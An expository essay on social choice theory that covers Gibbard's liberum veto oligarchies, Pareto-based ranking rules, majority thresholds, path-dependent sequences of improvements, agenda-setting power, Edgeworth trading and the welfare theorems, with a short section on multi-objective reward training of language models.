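Allowing ties to be intransitive avoids the need for a dictator, but Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, shows that it leads to a dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's". Gibbard wrote the paper in 1969–70 in response to Frederic Schick's proposal to drop the assumption that social indifference is transitive. He proved that Arrow's other conditions then allow only what he called *liberum veto oligarchies*, after the rule that let any single deputy block a bill in the old Polish parliament. In such a system, a group of people, which may be a single dictator, gets its way whenever all its members agree, whatever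 anyone else wants. Each member can also prevent society from ranking any option above one that he or she prefers.

The example with x, y and z shows why this happens with two people. Person 1 prefers x to y, and person 2 prefers y to x. Suppose society ranks y above x, as person 2 does. It must also rank x above z, because both people prefer x to z. It must therefore rank y above z, so person 2's preference also prevails over person 1's preference for z over y.

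By independence, person 2 wins every disagreement of this kind about y and z, which is enough to make person 2 a dictator. Suppose person 2 ranks y, z, x in that order, and person 1 puts z first. Society ranks y above z because person 2 wins that disagreement, and z above x because both people prefer z. So it ranks y above x however person 1 ranks them, which means person 2 also decides between y and x. Similar steps extend this power to every pair.

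So without a dictator, society can't rank y above x. The same argument with the two people's roles exchanged shows that it can't rank x above y either. It can only treat them as tied or leave them unranked, and Arrow's condition rules out both. If ties had to be transitive, a tie between x and y and a ranking of x above z would put y above z, which would again make person 2 a dictator. Leaving x and y unranked would make the ranking incomplete.

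Weymark's proof extends this argument to larger groups. A group is *decisive* if, for any x and y, society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do.

1. By the weak Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive. Since it is finite, there must be a smallest decisive group.
2. Suppose one or more members of that group prefer x to y, but society ranks y above x. Add a third option, w, which every member of the group considers worse than x. The members who prefer x to y rank w between them, and everyone outside the group prefers w to y. Society ranks x above w because the group is decisive, so it must rank y above w. But the only people who prefer y to w are the remaining members of the group. They have prevailed against everyone else, which would make them a smaller decisive group. That is impossible, so each member of the smallest decisive group can block a ranking.
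3. There can be only one such oligarchy. If there were two, the members of one could agree on a ranking that a member of the other was entitled to block.
4. Now add *anonymity*, the condition that the result does not change when people exchange preferences. If the oligarchy left someone out, exchanging that person with a member would produce a second oligarchy. So the oligarchy must include everyone.

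Anonymity therefore gives everyone a veto, and the strong Pareto principle settles the cases in which some people are indifferent. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen proved that the Pareto extension rule is the only method that always produces a complete, quasi-transitive ranking and satisfies unrestricted domain, independence, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle. Weymark proved in 1984 that if the ranking must be fully transitive but may be incomplete, only the strong Pareto rule satisfies the same four conditions.

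Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, describe these as the "closest" rules to Arrow's requirements that avoid a dictatorship. But adding a few more strict rankings can't bring them any closer. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) shows that a dictator still follows without requiring completeness or transitive ties, as long as x does not rank above z whenever x does not rank above y and y does not rank above z. Both Pareto rules avoid a dictator by violating this requirement in the example, where x ranks above z but y ranks neither above nor below either of them.

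Allowing a method to break the conditions for a few unusual combinations of preferences may not help much either. *Classification aggregation* (2026) extends a theorem about such methods to Gibbard's problem. The theorem shows that a method resembles an oligarchy, but only if the method comes extremely close to meeting the conditions.

Without anonymity, the oligarchy could be any size. Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible. A dictator ranks every pair except those he is indifferent between, whereas an oligarchy of everyone can't rank one option above another if any two people disagree about them.

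### Why a gap is better than a tie

Weymark points out that if no individual is indifferent between any two options, the set of undominated options is the same whether an oligarchy's disagreements produce ties or gaps. For the two Pareto rules, this is true even if some people are indifferent, because both rules rank one option strictly above another in exactly the same cases. In the example, x and y are undominated under either rule. Under the extension rule, both are also best, since each is at least as good as every other option, while under the strong Pareto rule no option is best. Someone who only wants to discard dominated options can use either rule.

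The difference matters when completing the ranking. The strong Pareto rule ranks only x above z, which leaves five possible complete rankings, since y can go above x, level with x, between x and z, level with z, or below z. Someone with a view about fairness or cost can choose among these without contradicting the rule. The extension rule leaves no such choice, because no transitive ranking can put x above z and y level with both. Suzumura proved in 1976 that a ranking can be extended to a complete and transitive one that keeps all its ties and strict preferences if and only if the original ranking is consistent in the sense defined above.

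Even if unranked pairs are treated as gaps rather than ties, it is risky to settle each pair separately. Suppose an official applies the Pareto test first and chooses the cheaper option whenever that test leaves a pair unranked. If x costs £3 million, y £2 million and z £1 million, the official ranks y above x and z above y on cost. But both people prefer x to z, so the official must rank x above z, and the rankings form a cycle. To avoid this, the official has to make each new ranking consistent with what the earlier ones imply. Having ranked y above x, and x above z, the official must also rank y above z, even though z is cheaper.

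Duddy and Piggins think it is more reasonable to give up completeness than transitivity. They quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, and they consider it even more doubtful for a society than for an individual. Their view seems right for the Pareto test. If a thousand people divide a fixed sum of money and each cares only about their own share, the extension rule counts giving it all to one person as exactly as good as giving everyone an equal share, although the Pareto test provides no evidence that the two are equally good.

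The extension rule is easier to defend if "tie" means only that neither option rules out the other. It is then unsurprising that x can tie with y, and y with z, while x is better than z. But in this sense, calling two options tied adds no information to calling them unranked, and the word "tie" is likely to be misread.

### Letting large majorities overrule small minorities

Both Pareto rules treat a pair of options that divides people 999 to 1 the same as one that divides them 500 to 500. In *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, Bossert and Suzumura (2006) ask whether a rule could let large majorities prevail if the ranking only had to be consistent, a weaker requirement than transitivity. They keep unrestricted domain, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, and replace independence with *neutrality*, a stronger condition that requires the rule to treat all options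 alike.

They prove that a rule may let *w* supporters of one option outvote *l* supporters of another only if

*w* + *l* > *l* × (the number of options).

With three options and 1,000 people, none of them indifferent, 667 people can outvote 333, because 3 × 333 = 999, which is less than 1,000. But 666 can't outvote 334, because 3 × 334 = 1,002, which is more than 1,000.

Nobody's own preferences go in a circle, so each person must disagree with at least one step of any cycle. A cycle through three options has three steps. If no more than 333 people disagree with each step, there are at most 999 disagreements, which is too few for 1,000 people, so the cycle can't occur. If 334 people disagree with each step, there are 1,002 disagreements, and a cycle is possible.

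More options make longer cycles possible, so the required majority rises. The table gives the figures for 1,000 people with no indifference.

| Number of options | Supporters needed | Largest minority they can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 667 | 333 |
| 4 | 751 | 249 |
| 10 | 901 | 99 |
| 100 | 991 | 9 |
| 999 | 999 | 1 |
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 | 0 |

When there are at least as many options as people, only the strong Pareto rule remains. Even 999 people can't always outvote one. Suppose 1,000 people rank 1,000 numbered options, and person 1 ranks them in numerical order. Person 2 starts with option 2 and puts option 1 last, person 3 starts with option 3 and puts options 1 and 2 last, in that order, and so on. Then 999 people prefer option 1 to option 2, 999 prefer option 2 to option 3, and so on until 999 prefer option 1,000 to option 1.

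*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) finds that such cycles also arise when the options are distributions of wellbeing. Any ranking that always favours a change that benefits everyone but one person has them. Restricting the number of distributions would help, but there are usually far too many for that to be realistic.

Bossert and Suzumura suggest applying their result to political elections, which usually have many voters and few candidates. The result is much less useful for choosing among policies that can vary in many details. Rae's twenty public works projects can be combined into more than a million possible lists, so any community of up to a million people would need unanimity. The required majority also depends on which options are on the agenda. With three options, 700 people could outvote 300, but the 300 could prevent this by adding a fourth option that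 nobody wants.

The rules that allow outvoting can also behave strangely. Suppose four people choose among three options under a rule that lets three outvote one:

- Persons 1 and 2: x, y, z
- Person 3: z, x, y
- Person 4: y, z, x

Then x beats y by three to one, and y beats z by three to one, but x and z are unranked because people divide two against two. So even strict preferences are not transitive under this rule. Another permissible rule, for seven people and three options, lets five people outvote two but leaves a pair unranked when six people disagree with one. Bossert and Suzumura (2012) show in *Quasi-transitive and Suzumura consistent relations* that requiring both consistency and transitive strict preferences rules out all these additional rules, leaving only the strong Pareto rule.

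Unlike the Pareto test, a rule of this kind can also let 667 people who gain a little outvote 333 who lose a great deal.

### What the veto blocks

Gibbard did not consider his theorem a good way out of Arrow's problem. In a passage quoted by Duddy and Piggins, he called the liberum veto oligarchy "a terrible way to govern a large group". A small oligarchy can ignore everyone else, while a large one will rarely agree, and if it includes the whole population, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy". In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) argues that the difficulty comes mainly from combining two of Arrow's requirements: that a choice among the available options should not depend on people's preferences about unavailable ones, and that a single ranking, which does not change with what is available, should determine every choice.

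Gibbard is right that the extension rule decides very little, but whether it causes paralysis depends on what happens after a tie. The veto only prevents society from ranking an option above one that the objector prefers. In the example, person 1 can stop society from ranking y above x, but an official who is free to choose between tied options can still pick y. A Pareto-only rule gives person 1 more protection if x is the baseline, because x then stays in place. So treating unranked pairs as ties may reduce paralysis, but only by leaving more decisions to whoever breaks the ties.

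Duddy and Piggins object instead that a single dissenter can turn a clear ranking into a tie or a gap. They propose a *proportional rule*, which gives each ranking a degree of truth between 0 and 1 according to the share of people who agree with it. If 999 people out of 1,000 prefer x to y, it is true to degree 0.999 that society prefers x. The dissenter can keep the figure below 1 but can't force it to 0. Whether this rule satisfies a form of quasi-transitivity depends on how one defines quasi-transitivity for degrees of truth, and Duddy and Piggins prove that under some definitions everyone regains a full veto.

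The proportional rule usefully distinguishes near-unanimity from an even split, but a decision-maker still needs to know what degree of truth is high enough. If 0.999 is enough, 999 people can outvote one, and with 1,000 options that can produce a cycle.

Suzuki (2026), in *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, applies the extension rule outside social choice, to rank people by the performance of the teams they belong to. For a single criterion, such as research, an existing method called *Lex-cel* compares two people by how many of the best-performing teams each belongs to, then by how many of the next best, and so on. With several criteria, Suzuki treats each criterion's ranking as if it were a person's preferences and applies the extension rule. One person ranks above another overall if they rank higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. If each ranks higher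 on some criterion, the two tie. Suzuki shows that several stronger sets of requirements contradict one another, then proves that this is the only method that satisfies a weaker set.

Suzuki's example has the same pattern as x, y and z. From best to worst, lex-cel ranks three researchers 1, 3, 2 for research and 3, 2, 1 for teaching. Researcher 1 therefore ties with both others, but researcher 3 ranks above researcher 2. A university with one job to fill can choose researcher 1 or researcher 3. If it reasons that researcher 2 is as good as researcher 1, and researcher 1 as good as researcher 3, it may hire researcher 2 over researcher 3, who ranks higher in both research and teaching.

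## Making improvements one at a time and where the sequence ends

A group can apply a Pareto-only rule repeatedly. It adopts one improvement, takes the result as its new baseline and looks for another. If there are finitely many options, the process must stop. Dominance is transitive, so each option the group adopts dominates all the earlier ones, and the group can never return to one. With 50 options, it can make at most 49 moves.

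The process ends at an efficient option only if the group keeps making improvements until no feasible option dominates its current one. The group therefore has to consider every feasible option before it stops. If it stops because nobody has thought of another improvement, its current option may still be far from efficient.

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) prove in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* that agents dividing a finite set of indivisible items can make deals in any order and still end at an efficient allocation, provided that they find every deal that everyone involved would accept. The proof requires people to accept deals that leave them neither better nor worse off, as long as someone gains. If everyone had to gain, a woman with a ladder she never uses could refuse to give it to a neighbour who needs it but has nothing to offer in return.

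With infinitely many options, the process may never get close to an efficient one. Suppose a fund could pay each of two people 10, but the proposals give each of them 1/2, then another 1/4, then another 1/8, and so on. Every proposal passes, yet neither person's total ever reaches 1.

A finite sequence can also be very long. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* gives no useful upper limit on the number of deals, and *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (2011) describes two-agent cases in which the number grows exponentially with the number of items. In these cases, only one of the two agents gains during the sequence, and a single deal could have produced the same final allocation.

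### How the first step shapes the result

Suppose two people are at (2, 2) and can move to (3, 5), (5, 3) or (4, 2.5). All three are Pareto improvements, and the first two are efficient. If the pair adopt (3, 5), they can't later move to (5, 3), because person 2 would fall from 5 to 3. They also can't move from (5, 3) to (3, 5), because person 1 would lose.

The smaller step to (4, 2.5) also rules out (3, 5), since person 1 would fall from 4 to 3. The only improvement left is (5, 3). Person 2 has gained half a point but can no longer get the three-point gain that (3, 5) would have given her. The Pareto test doesn't count this as a loss because it compares her position only with the current baseline, not with what she could have had.

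Economists call a process *path-dependent* if its result depends on the order of the steps. Here the result also depends on which intermediate options exist. If the pair pick one of the three improvements at random and continue from there, they end at (5, 3) two times out of three. Without (4, 2.5), they would end there half the time.

### The power to make proposals

If person 1 chooses the first proposal, he can propose (5, 3), which gives him 5, or (4, 2.5), which gives him 4. Person 2 can refuse, but if the only alternative is to stay at (2, 2), she does better by accepting either one.

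Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse this power in votes on public spending. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget, makes one proposal. Voters either accept it or get a fall-back budget fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal show that the worse the fall-back is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get them to accept.

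Their model uses majority rule, but a small example shows how the same power works under a Pareto-only rule. Suppose three voters want budgets of 60, 80 and 100, and each prefers budgets closer to their own figure. If the fall-back is 50, the second voter will accept any budget from 50 to 110, because 110 is as far above 80 as 50 is below it. The first voter will accept only budgets from 50 to 70.

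| Fall-back budget | Largest budget a majority accepts | Largest budget everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 110 | 70 |
| 20 | 140 | 100 |

Requiring unanimity restrains the setter, but a poor fall-back still helps her. When the fall-back budget drops from 50 to 20, the largest budget she can get everyone to accept rises from 70 to 100, although the first voter wants only 60.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them. In the example, if the law guarantees the setter 50 instead of 20, the budget under majority rule falls from 140 to 110, which all three voters prefer. Oregon had such a guarantee. Its school districts could raise, without a vote, an amount tied to their 1916 spending and increased by 6 percent a year. The fall-back therefore varied widely between districts, for reasons unrelated to their current budgets.

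A setter who can make several proposals in a row gains even more under majority rule. Suppose she and three voters, A, B and C, each have 25 of a total of 100. She makes three proposals, and each gives two of the voters slightly more than they have at the time:

| | Setter | A | B | C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | |
| First proposal | 48 | 26 | 26 | 0 | A and B |
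| Second proposal | 72 | 27 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 97 | 0 | 1 | 2 | B and C |

These voters look only one step ahead, but foresight would not necessarily protect them. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. They prove that she gets her favourite outcome, even if voters foresee everything, under two conditions. There must be enough rounds before a known deadline, and from any other outcome there must be some change that she and a majority both want. The second condition holds when money can change hands, and three rounds are then enough.

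That result about money covers only voting rules that give nobody a veto. Under a Pareto-only rule, C would block the first proposal, and no sequence of proposals could take anyone below their starting position. The setter could then take only the gains from leaving the baseline, though she may be able to keep nearly all of them.

### When the way to a better option leads through a loss

Suppose the pair at (2, 2) could also reach (6, 6), but only by passing through (1, 8). For example, they may have to close a road on person 1's side of town for a year before they can open a better one. Both would like to reach (6, 6), which dominates (2, 2). But person 1 loses a point in the first step, so the rule doesn't allow that step.

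The second step would fail as well, because moving from (1, 8) to (6, 6) would lower person 2's score by two points. So even if person 1 volunteered to accept a loss in the first step, person 2 could use the rule to block the second.

Such traps don't arise everywhere. *Accessibility of Pareto Optima* (Cornet, 2026) gives conditions under which people can reach any efficient option that they all like at least as much as their starting point, by a path on which no step makes anyone worse off. The conditions cover some models of barter and of planning for public goods. They guarantee only that such a path to each of these options exists, and people who take improvements as they come may follow a different one.

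### Trading in pairs and in larger groups

Economists have studied sequences of improvements mostly as a theory of trade. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth described two people who keep revising a contract as long as both consent, and stop on what he called the *contract curve*, where no further change would suit both. *Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle* (Dognini, 2025) presents this as one of two rival accounts of how markets settle. In the other, by Léon Walras, nobody trades until prices have adjusted so that supply equals demand.

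In the 1960s, Hirofumi Uzawa and Frank Hahn turned Edgeworth's idea into a formal model, now known as the *Edgeworth process*. People trade whenever some group can gain by trading at current prices, and prices change if no such trade is possible. Each trade raises the sum of people's utilities. The sum can't grow without limit when the stock of goods is fixed, so trading eventually settles. This argument requires far weaker assumptions about people's preferences than proofs that Walras's process settles do.

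Who gets what in the Edgeworth process depends on the trades made along the way. *Decentralized Pure Exchange Processes on Networks* (2018) explains that each trade changes what people own and therefore which results are still possible, whereas in Walras's account the result depends only on what people owned at the start. Axtell (2005) finds that decentralised trade always settles, but that its result is also path-dependent and that it changes the distribution of wealth. Dognini treats the order of trades as random and uses simulations to estimate how likely each point on the contract curve is.

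A more practical difficulty is finding the trades. Fisher (1975), in *The Stability of General Equilibrium*, objects that the only trade that would help anyone may be a complicated swap among millions of people, yet in the Edgeworth process it is assumed to happen. Fisher reports a proof by David Schmeidler that if any helpful trade exists, there is one with no more participants than there are goods. This doesn't help much if, as is usual in economic theory, bread today and bread next year count as different goods, because the number of goods is then very large.

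Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, give a simple case in which no two people can help each other but three can. With names and goods added, it looks like this:

| | Holds | Value of an apple | Value of a loaf | Value of a cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | an apple and a loaf | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Jon | a loaf and a cheese | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Kim | a cheese and an apple | 1 | 0 | 2 |

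Ines would like Kim's apple, but all she has to offer is a loaf, which Kim doesn't want. Jon and Kim have the same problem with the people who hold what they want. So if people trade only in pairs, they each stay at 3 points. But if Ines gives her loaf to Jon, Jon gives his cheese to Kim, and Kim gives her apple to Ines, each has 4 points.

Ines could also do this with two ordinary swaps, trading her loaf for Jon's cheese and then the cheese for Kim's apple. But she has no use for cheese, so the first swap would leave her a point worse off, and a rule that requires every step to be an improvement would block it. Such a rule prevents people from acting as middlemen for goods they don't want themselves.

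Money solves the problem here. If all three have coins that they value, Jon can buy Ines's loaf for 1.5, Kim can buy Jon's cheese for 1.5, and Ines can buy Kim's apple for 1.5. Both sides gain half a point from each sale. Goldman and Starr restate the general result, which Feldman (1973) proved in *Bilateral Trading, Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality*: if everyone holds some of one good that they value, an allocation that no pair can improve is efficient. A single trader who holds some of every good, like a general store, has the same effect. Goldman and Starr extend this to larger groups. If all but one person hold some of a common good, trades among up to three people are enough, and each further person without it raises that limit by one.

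These results assume that people can trade goods in small amounts. When they can't, trading one item at a time may not be enough, even if people can pay each other. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, one agent owns two items that are worth 7 to it together but only 2 and 3 separately. A second agent values them at 8 together and 3 each separately. If the first agent sells one item, it loses at least 4 in value and the second gains only 3, so they can't agree on a price. But if the first agent sells both items for 7.5, each agent gains 0.5.

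Without money, agents may need almost any deal to reach an efficient allocation. Endriss and colleagues prove that for any deal that doesn't split into separate deals among separate groups, however many agents and items it involves, there is a situation in which no sequence of improvements reaches an efficient allocation without that exact deal. This is true even if each agent regards every bundle of items as simply good or bad. They find an exception when each item is either useful or useless to an agent, whatever else the agent holds, because agents can then reach an efficient allocation by handing over one item at a time.

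So a rule that lets departments propose only two-way swaps may leave improvements undiscovered even if it runs forever.

### Training a language model on several scores

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model to do well on several scores at once. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as parties to a negotiation. Each score comes from a *reward model*, a program that estimates how good a response is in one respect.

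Training changes a model in many small steps, and some methods look for steps that improve every score at once. Tan and colleagues argue that these methods stall when raising one score lowers another, even though a better model may lie beyond a "valley" in which one score has to fall first. They criticise methods that maximise a fixed weighted sum of the scores for the same reason, although a weighted sum isn't a Pareto rule, since it allows one score to fall if the others rise enough.

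Their own method, *Pareto-Lenient Consensus*, tolerates some losses. For each word or part of a word the model produces, the method estimates whether the choice was better or worse than expected on each score. If it was worse on one score but better on balance across the others, the method reduces the penalty from that score. The penalty shrinks as the gain on the other scores grows, and returns in full when there is no longer a gain.

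The penalty shrinks by a proportion that depends on how much the other scores gain, but not on how much the losing score falls. When the only scores are helpfulness and harmlessness, a given gain in helpfulness cuts the penalty for a severe drop in harmlessness by the same proportion as the penalty for a slight drop.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rate the responses. They compared it with three other methods. *Rewarded Soups* blends models trained separately on each score, *Reward in Context* puts information about the scores into the prompt, and *GAPO* searches for changes that improve all the scores together. The table gives the average ratings when helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weight.

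| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |
| Reward in Context | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |

The lenient method did better than the other three on both ratings, so it dominates them if only the two averages matter. It doesn't dominate a model that Tan and colleagues trained on a single score, which got 5.79 for helpfulness and 8.47 for harmlessness. Ratings varied from one response to another with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so a method with a higher average could still give worse answers to many individual questions.

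The comparison with GAPO is the most relevant to a Pareto-only rule, because GAPO is the method that requires all objectives to improve together. But it also differs from Tan and colleagues' method in other ways, so its lower ratings don't prove that this requirement made it stall. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues removed the leniency from their own method, and its scores levelled off lower. But that version maximises a weighted sum, so the test is only weak evidence about strict Pareto rules.

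They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the method eventually settles at a point where lowering any one score further could raise the others only a little. A score that fell during training may not recover, so a developer who wants every score to end at least as high as it began still has to compare the finished model with the original.

Temporary losses are also easier to accept in training than in a town, because nobody has to use the half-trained model. In the town, if the pair move from (2, 2) through (1, 8), person 1 has to live with the closed road.

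### Packages, foresight and bargaining over the final outcome

One remedy is to approve several steps as a package, as with Rae's public works projects. Suppose the pair spends one year at (1, 8) and then nine years at (6, 6). Over the decade, person 1 would get 1 + 54 = 55 and person 2 would get 8 + 54 = 62, compared with 20 each from staying at (2, 2), so the package is a Pareto improvement. But after the first year person 2 would rather stay at (1, 8), so the agreement has to take away her veto over the second step. If person 1 doubts that the agreement will hold, he should refuse the first step.

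People could instead look ahead and accept a loss now for a later gain. This would be enough for Ines, because Kim will still want the cheese when Ines offers it, but not for person 1, because person 2 will not want to leave (1, 8). Without a binding agreement, then, foresight works only if the people who must consent later will still have a reason to do so.

Foresight can also make people refuse improvements. A far-sighted person 2 may reject (4, 2.5) because it rules out (3, 5), and person 1 may reject (3, 5) in the hope of (5, 3). If both hold out, they stay at (2, 2). In *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions on the Persistence of Inefficiencies*, Gomes and Jehiel study processes in which each move needs the approval of certain people. They find that even far-sighted people can end up in an inefficient position or keep cycling between positions. But if people are patient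 enough, the starting point has no effect on where they end up in the long run.

The pair could also bargain over the final outcome before taking any step. They would compare (3, 5) directly with (5, 3), so nobody could determine the outcome by proposing (4, 2.5) first. If they can't agree, they could toss a coin, which gives each of them an expected 4 and so improves on (2, 2) ex ante. But they would have to identify the efficient options first, and they would gain nothing while they searched and argued.

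If the search is likely to take long, they could adopt (4, 2.5) provisionally and keep (2, 2) as the baseline for later proposals. A move to (3, 5) would then still pass, because both people would be better off than at (2, 2). But a move from (3, 5) to (5, 3) would also pass, and so would a move back. They would need to agree on when to stop and on a standard other than the Pareto test, such as fairness, for choosing between the two.

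## Checking how an efficient outcome divides the gains

A group can make every Pareto improvement it finds and still end up with one person holding nearly everything. Suppose two people divide 100 units of something, and each wants as much as possible. Once they have shared out all 100, neither can gain unless the other loses, so every full division is efficient, including (100, 0). The division (50, 49) is inefficient because it wastes a unit.

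There are 101 ways to divide all 100 units between two people in whole units. Only two of these divisions, (50, 50) and (51, 49), dominate (50, 49), and the other 99 are unranked against it. Those 99 include (100, 0), so here too an efficient option doesn't always dominate an inefficient one. A Pareto-only rule lets the pair hand out the last unit if they start at (50, 49), but allows no change if they start at (100, 0).

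Sen made the best-known objection to treating efficiency as enough. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, he wrote that if stopping Nero from burning Rome would have made Nero worse off, then letting him burn it was Pareto-efficient. A society can be efficient in this sense, Sen wrote, and "still be perfectly disgusting". In his Nobel lecture, he added that efficiency can't address distribution, because distribution always involves a conflict of interests. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, points out that an outcome can be efficient even when a dictator consumes everything except what his slaves need to stay alive. A famine can be efficient too, if the only way to relieve it is to take food from people who would survive anyway. Hammond still thinks an acceptable outcome has to be efficient, since otherwise someone could gain at nobody's expense.

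### What competitive markets achieve

Economists pay so much attention to efficiency partly because of two theorems that connect it with competitive markets.

Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive market in equilibrium produces an efficient outcome if everything people care about has a price, no buyer or seller can influence prices, and some small change in what a person consumes would always make that person better off. In *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, Blaug lists the main exceptions as externalities (effects on other people that prices don't reflect, such as pollution), public goods, economies of scale and imperfect information.

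A small example shows how the proof works. Lena and Omar have £10 each, and a market sells ten apples and ten loaves at £1 apiece. An apple is worth 2 points to Lena and a loaf 1, while Omar values them the other way round. Lena buys all the apples and Omar all the loaves, so each has 20 points. No other division could make Lena better off without hurting Omar. Anything she prefers to her ten apples must cost more than £10, or she would have bought it. Anything Omar likes at least as much as his ten loaves must cost at least £10, or he could have bought it and spent the change on something extra. The two shares together would therefore cost more than £20, but all the apples and loaves cost only £20.

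Conversely, under the second theorem, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Suppose the government wants Lena to have all the apples and two loaves, and Omar to have the other eight loaves. It can give Lena £22 and Omar £8. With apples at £2 and loaves at £1, they can buy these shares, and neither would rather buy anything else.

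A graph with apples on one axis and loaves on the other can show why suitable prices exist. One region contains the total quantities the economy can supply. Another contains the totals large enough to make everyone better off than under the chosen outcome. If that outcome is efficient, the two regions can't overlap. If they are also *convex*, meaning neither has a dent in its edge, a straight line fits between them, and its slope gives the relative price of apples and loaves. At that price, nobody can afford anything better than their share of the chosen outcome.

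The second theorem therefore needs stronger assumptions than the first. People must like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one, and production can't have economies of scale. Otherwise, the regions would have dents. Hammond also must exclude outcomes so unequal that the rich would gain nothing even if they took all that the poor have, so his proof doesn't cover divisions like (100, 0). Even with the right distribution of wealth, the market may settle at a different equilibrium from the one the government wanted.

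### Taxing what people can hide

The second theorem relies on *lump-sum* transfers, which are payments that nobody can change by behaving differently. Suppose a surgeon could earn £100,000 a year and a porter £25,000. If the surgeon owes £30,000 in tax based on what she could earn, she owes it even if she takes a year off, so the tax doesn't reduce her reward for working. But the government can't observe ability. If it asks her whether she could be a surgeon, she has a reason to say no, and she could take a porter's job to support her denial.

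In practice, governments tax what people earn, which reduces the reward for working. Age is easier to observe and harder to fake, but it reveals little about ability. Stiglitz, in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, concludes that limits on information make it impossible to separate questions of equity from questions of efficiency.

Imperfect information undermines the first theorem as well. An outcome is *constrained-efficient* if no Pareto improvement is possible given the existing limits on information and markets. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) prove in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that markets with imperfect information generally fail to meet even this weaker standard.

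An outcome is inefficient if the government could introduce a small tax, pay or charge each household whatever keeps it exactly as well off as before, and have money left over. In an ordinary competitive market nothing would be left, because when a price rises slightly, sellers gain what buyers lose. When information is imperfect, however, the tax also affects things that nobody pays for directly, such as the average quality of the goods on sale. Those effects would cancel out only by coincidence. For example, insured drivers don't bear the full cost of their accidents, so a small tax on alcohol that makes them drive more safely leaves a surplus. As the tax rises, each further increase harms drinkers more, and eventually that harm exceeds the savings from fewer accidents.

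Greenwald and Stiglitz assume that the government can pay each household a different amount. That can require information the government doesn't have, as in the standard example of used cars. Suppose 100 people own good cars, worth £5,000 to them and £6,000 to buyers, and another 100 own bad cars, worth £1,000 to them and £2,000 to buyers. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. They would pay £4,000 for a car picked at random, but owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are sold, for £2,000 each.

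A subsidy of about £1,000 per sale would persuade everyone to sell and create £100,000 of gains from trade. It would cost about £200,000, and the people who gained would be the owners of bad cars, who would receive £5,000 instead of £2,000. For nobody to lose, the government would have to recover the cost from those owners. But if it knew who they were, it could tell buyers which cars were bad, and no subsidy would be needed. This problem doesn't arise when people are alike. If every driver drinks the same amount, for example, an equal rebate compensates them all for a tax on alcohol.

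### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists accept that taxes discourage work but still want to deal with efficiency and distribution separately. They think taxes and benefits should determine who gets what, and other laws should be efficient.

*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell 1994) defends this division of labour. Suppose high earners pay income tax at 30 percent, and an inefficient legal rule transfers another 1 percent of their income to the poor. High earners then keep 69 cents of each extra dollar. If the government adopts an efficient rule and raises the tax to 31 percent, they still keep 69 cents, so they work as much as before. The poor can receive as much as before, and the resources that the old rule wasted can be shared.

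In Kaplow and Shavell's main example, an efficient rule makes people pay for the harm they cause, and each person's expected cost from accidents is $1,000. A redistributive rule instead ties damages to income, so the expected cost rises steadily from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone with an income of $100,000. If incomes are spread evenly over that range, the average cost is $1,250, which is higher than under the efficient rule because the rich take too much care and the poor too little. Kaplow and Shavell then bring back the efficient rule and adjust the income tax so that each person's tax and expected accident cost add up to the same total as under the redistributive rule.

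| | No income | Income of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Redistributive rule: tax | receives $2,000 | pays $18,000 |
| Redistributive rule: accidents | costs $500 | costs $2,000 |
| Redistributive rule: total | gains $1,500 | loses $20,000 |
| Efficient rule: new tax | receives $2,500 | pays $19,000 |
| Efficient rule: accidents | costs $1,000 | costs $1,000 |
| Efficient rule: total | gains $1,500 | loses $20,000 |

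The new tax raises $250 more per person, which the government can return to everyone, so in theory the switch is a Pareto improvement. Kaplow and Shavell concede that in practice a few people might lose, because people with the same income can fare differently under the same rule. A strict Pareto test would then reject the switch.

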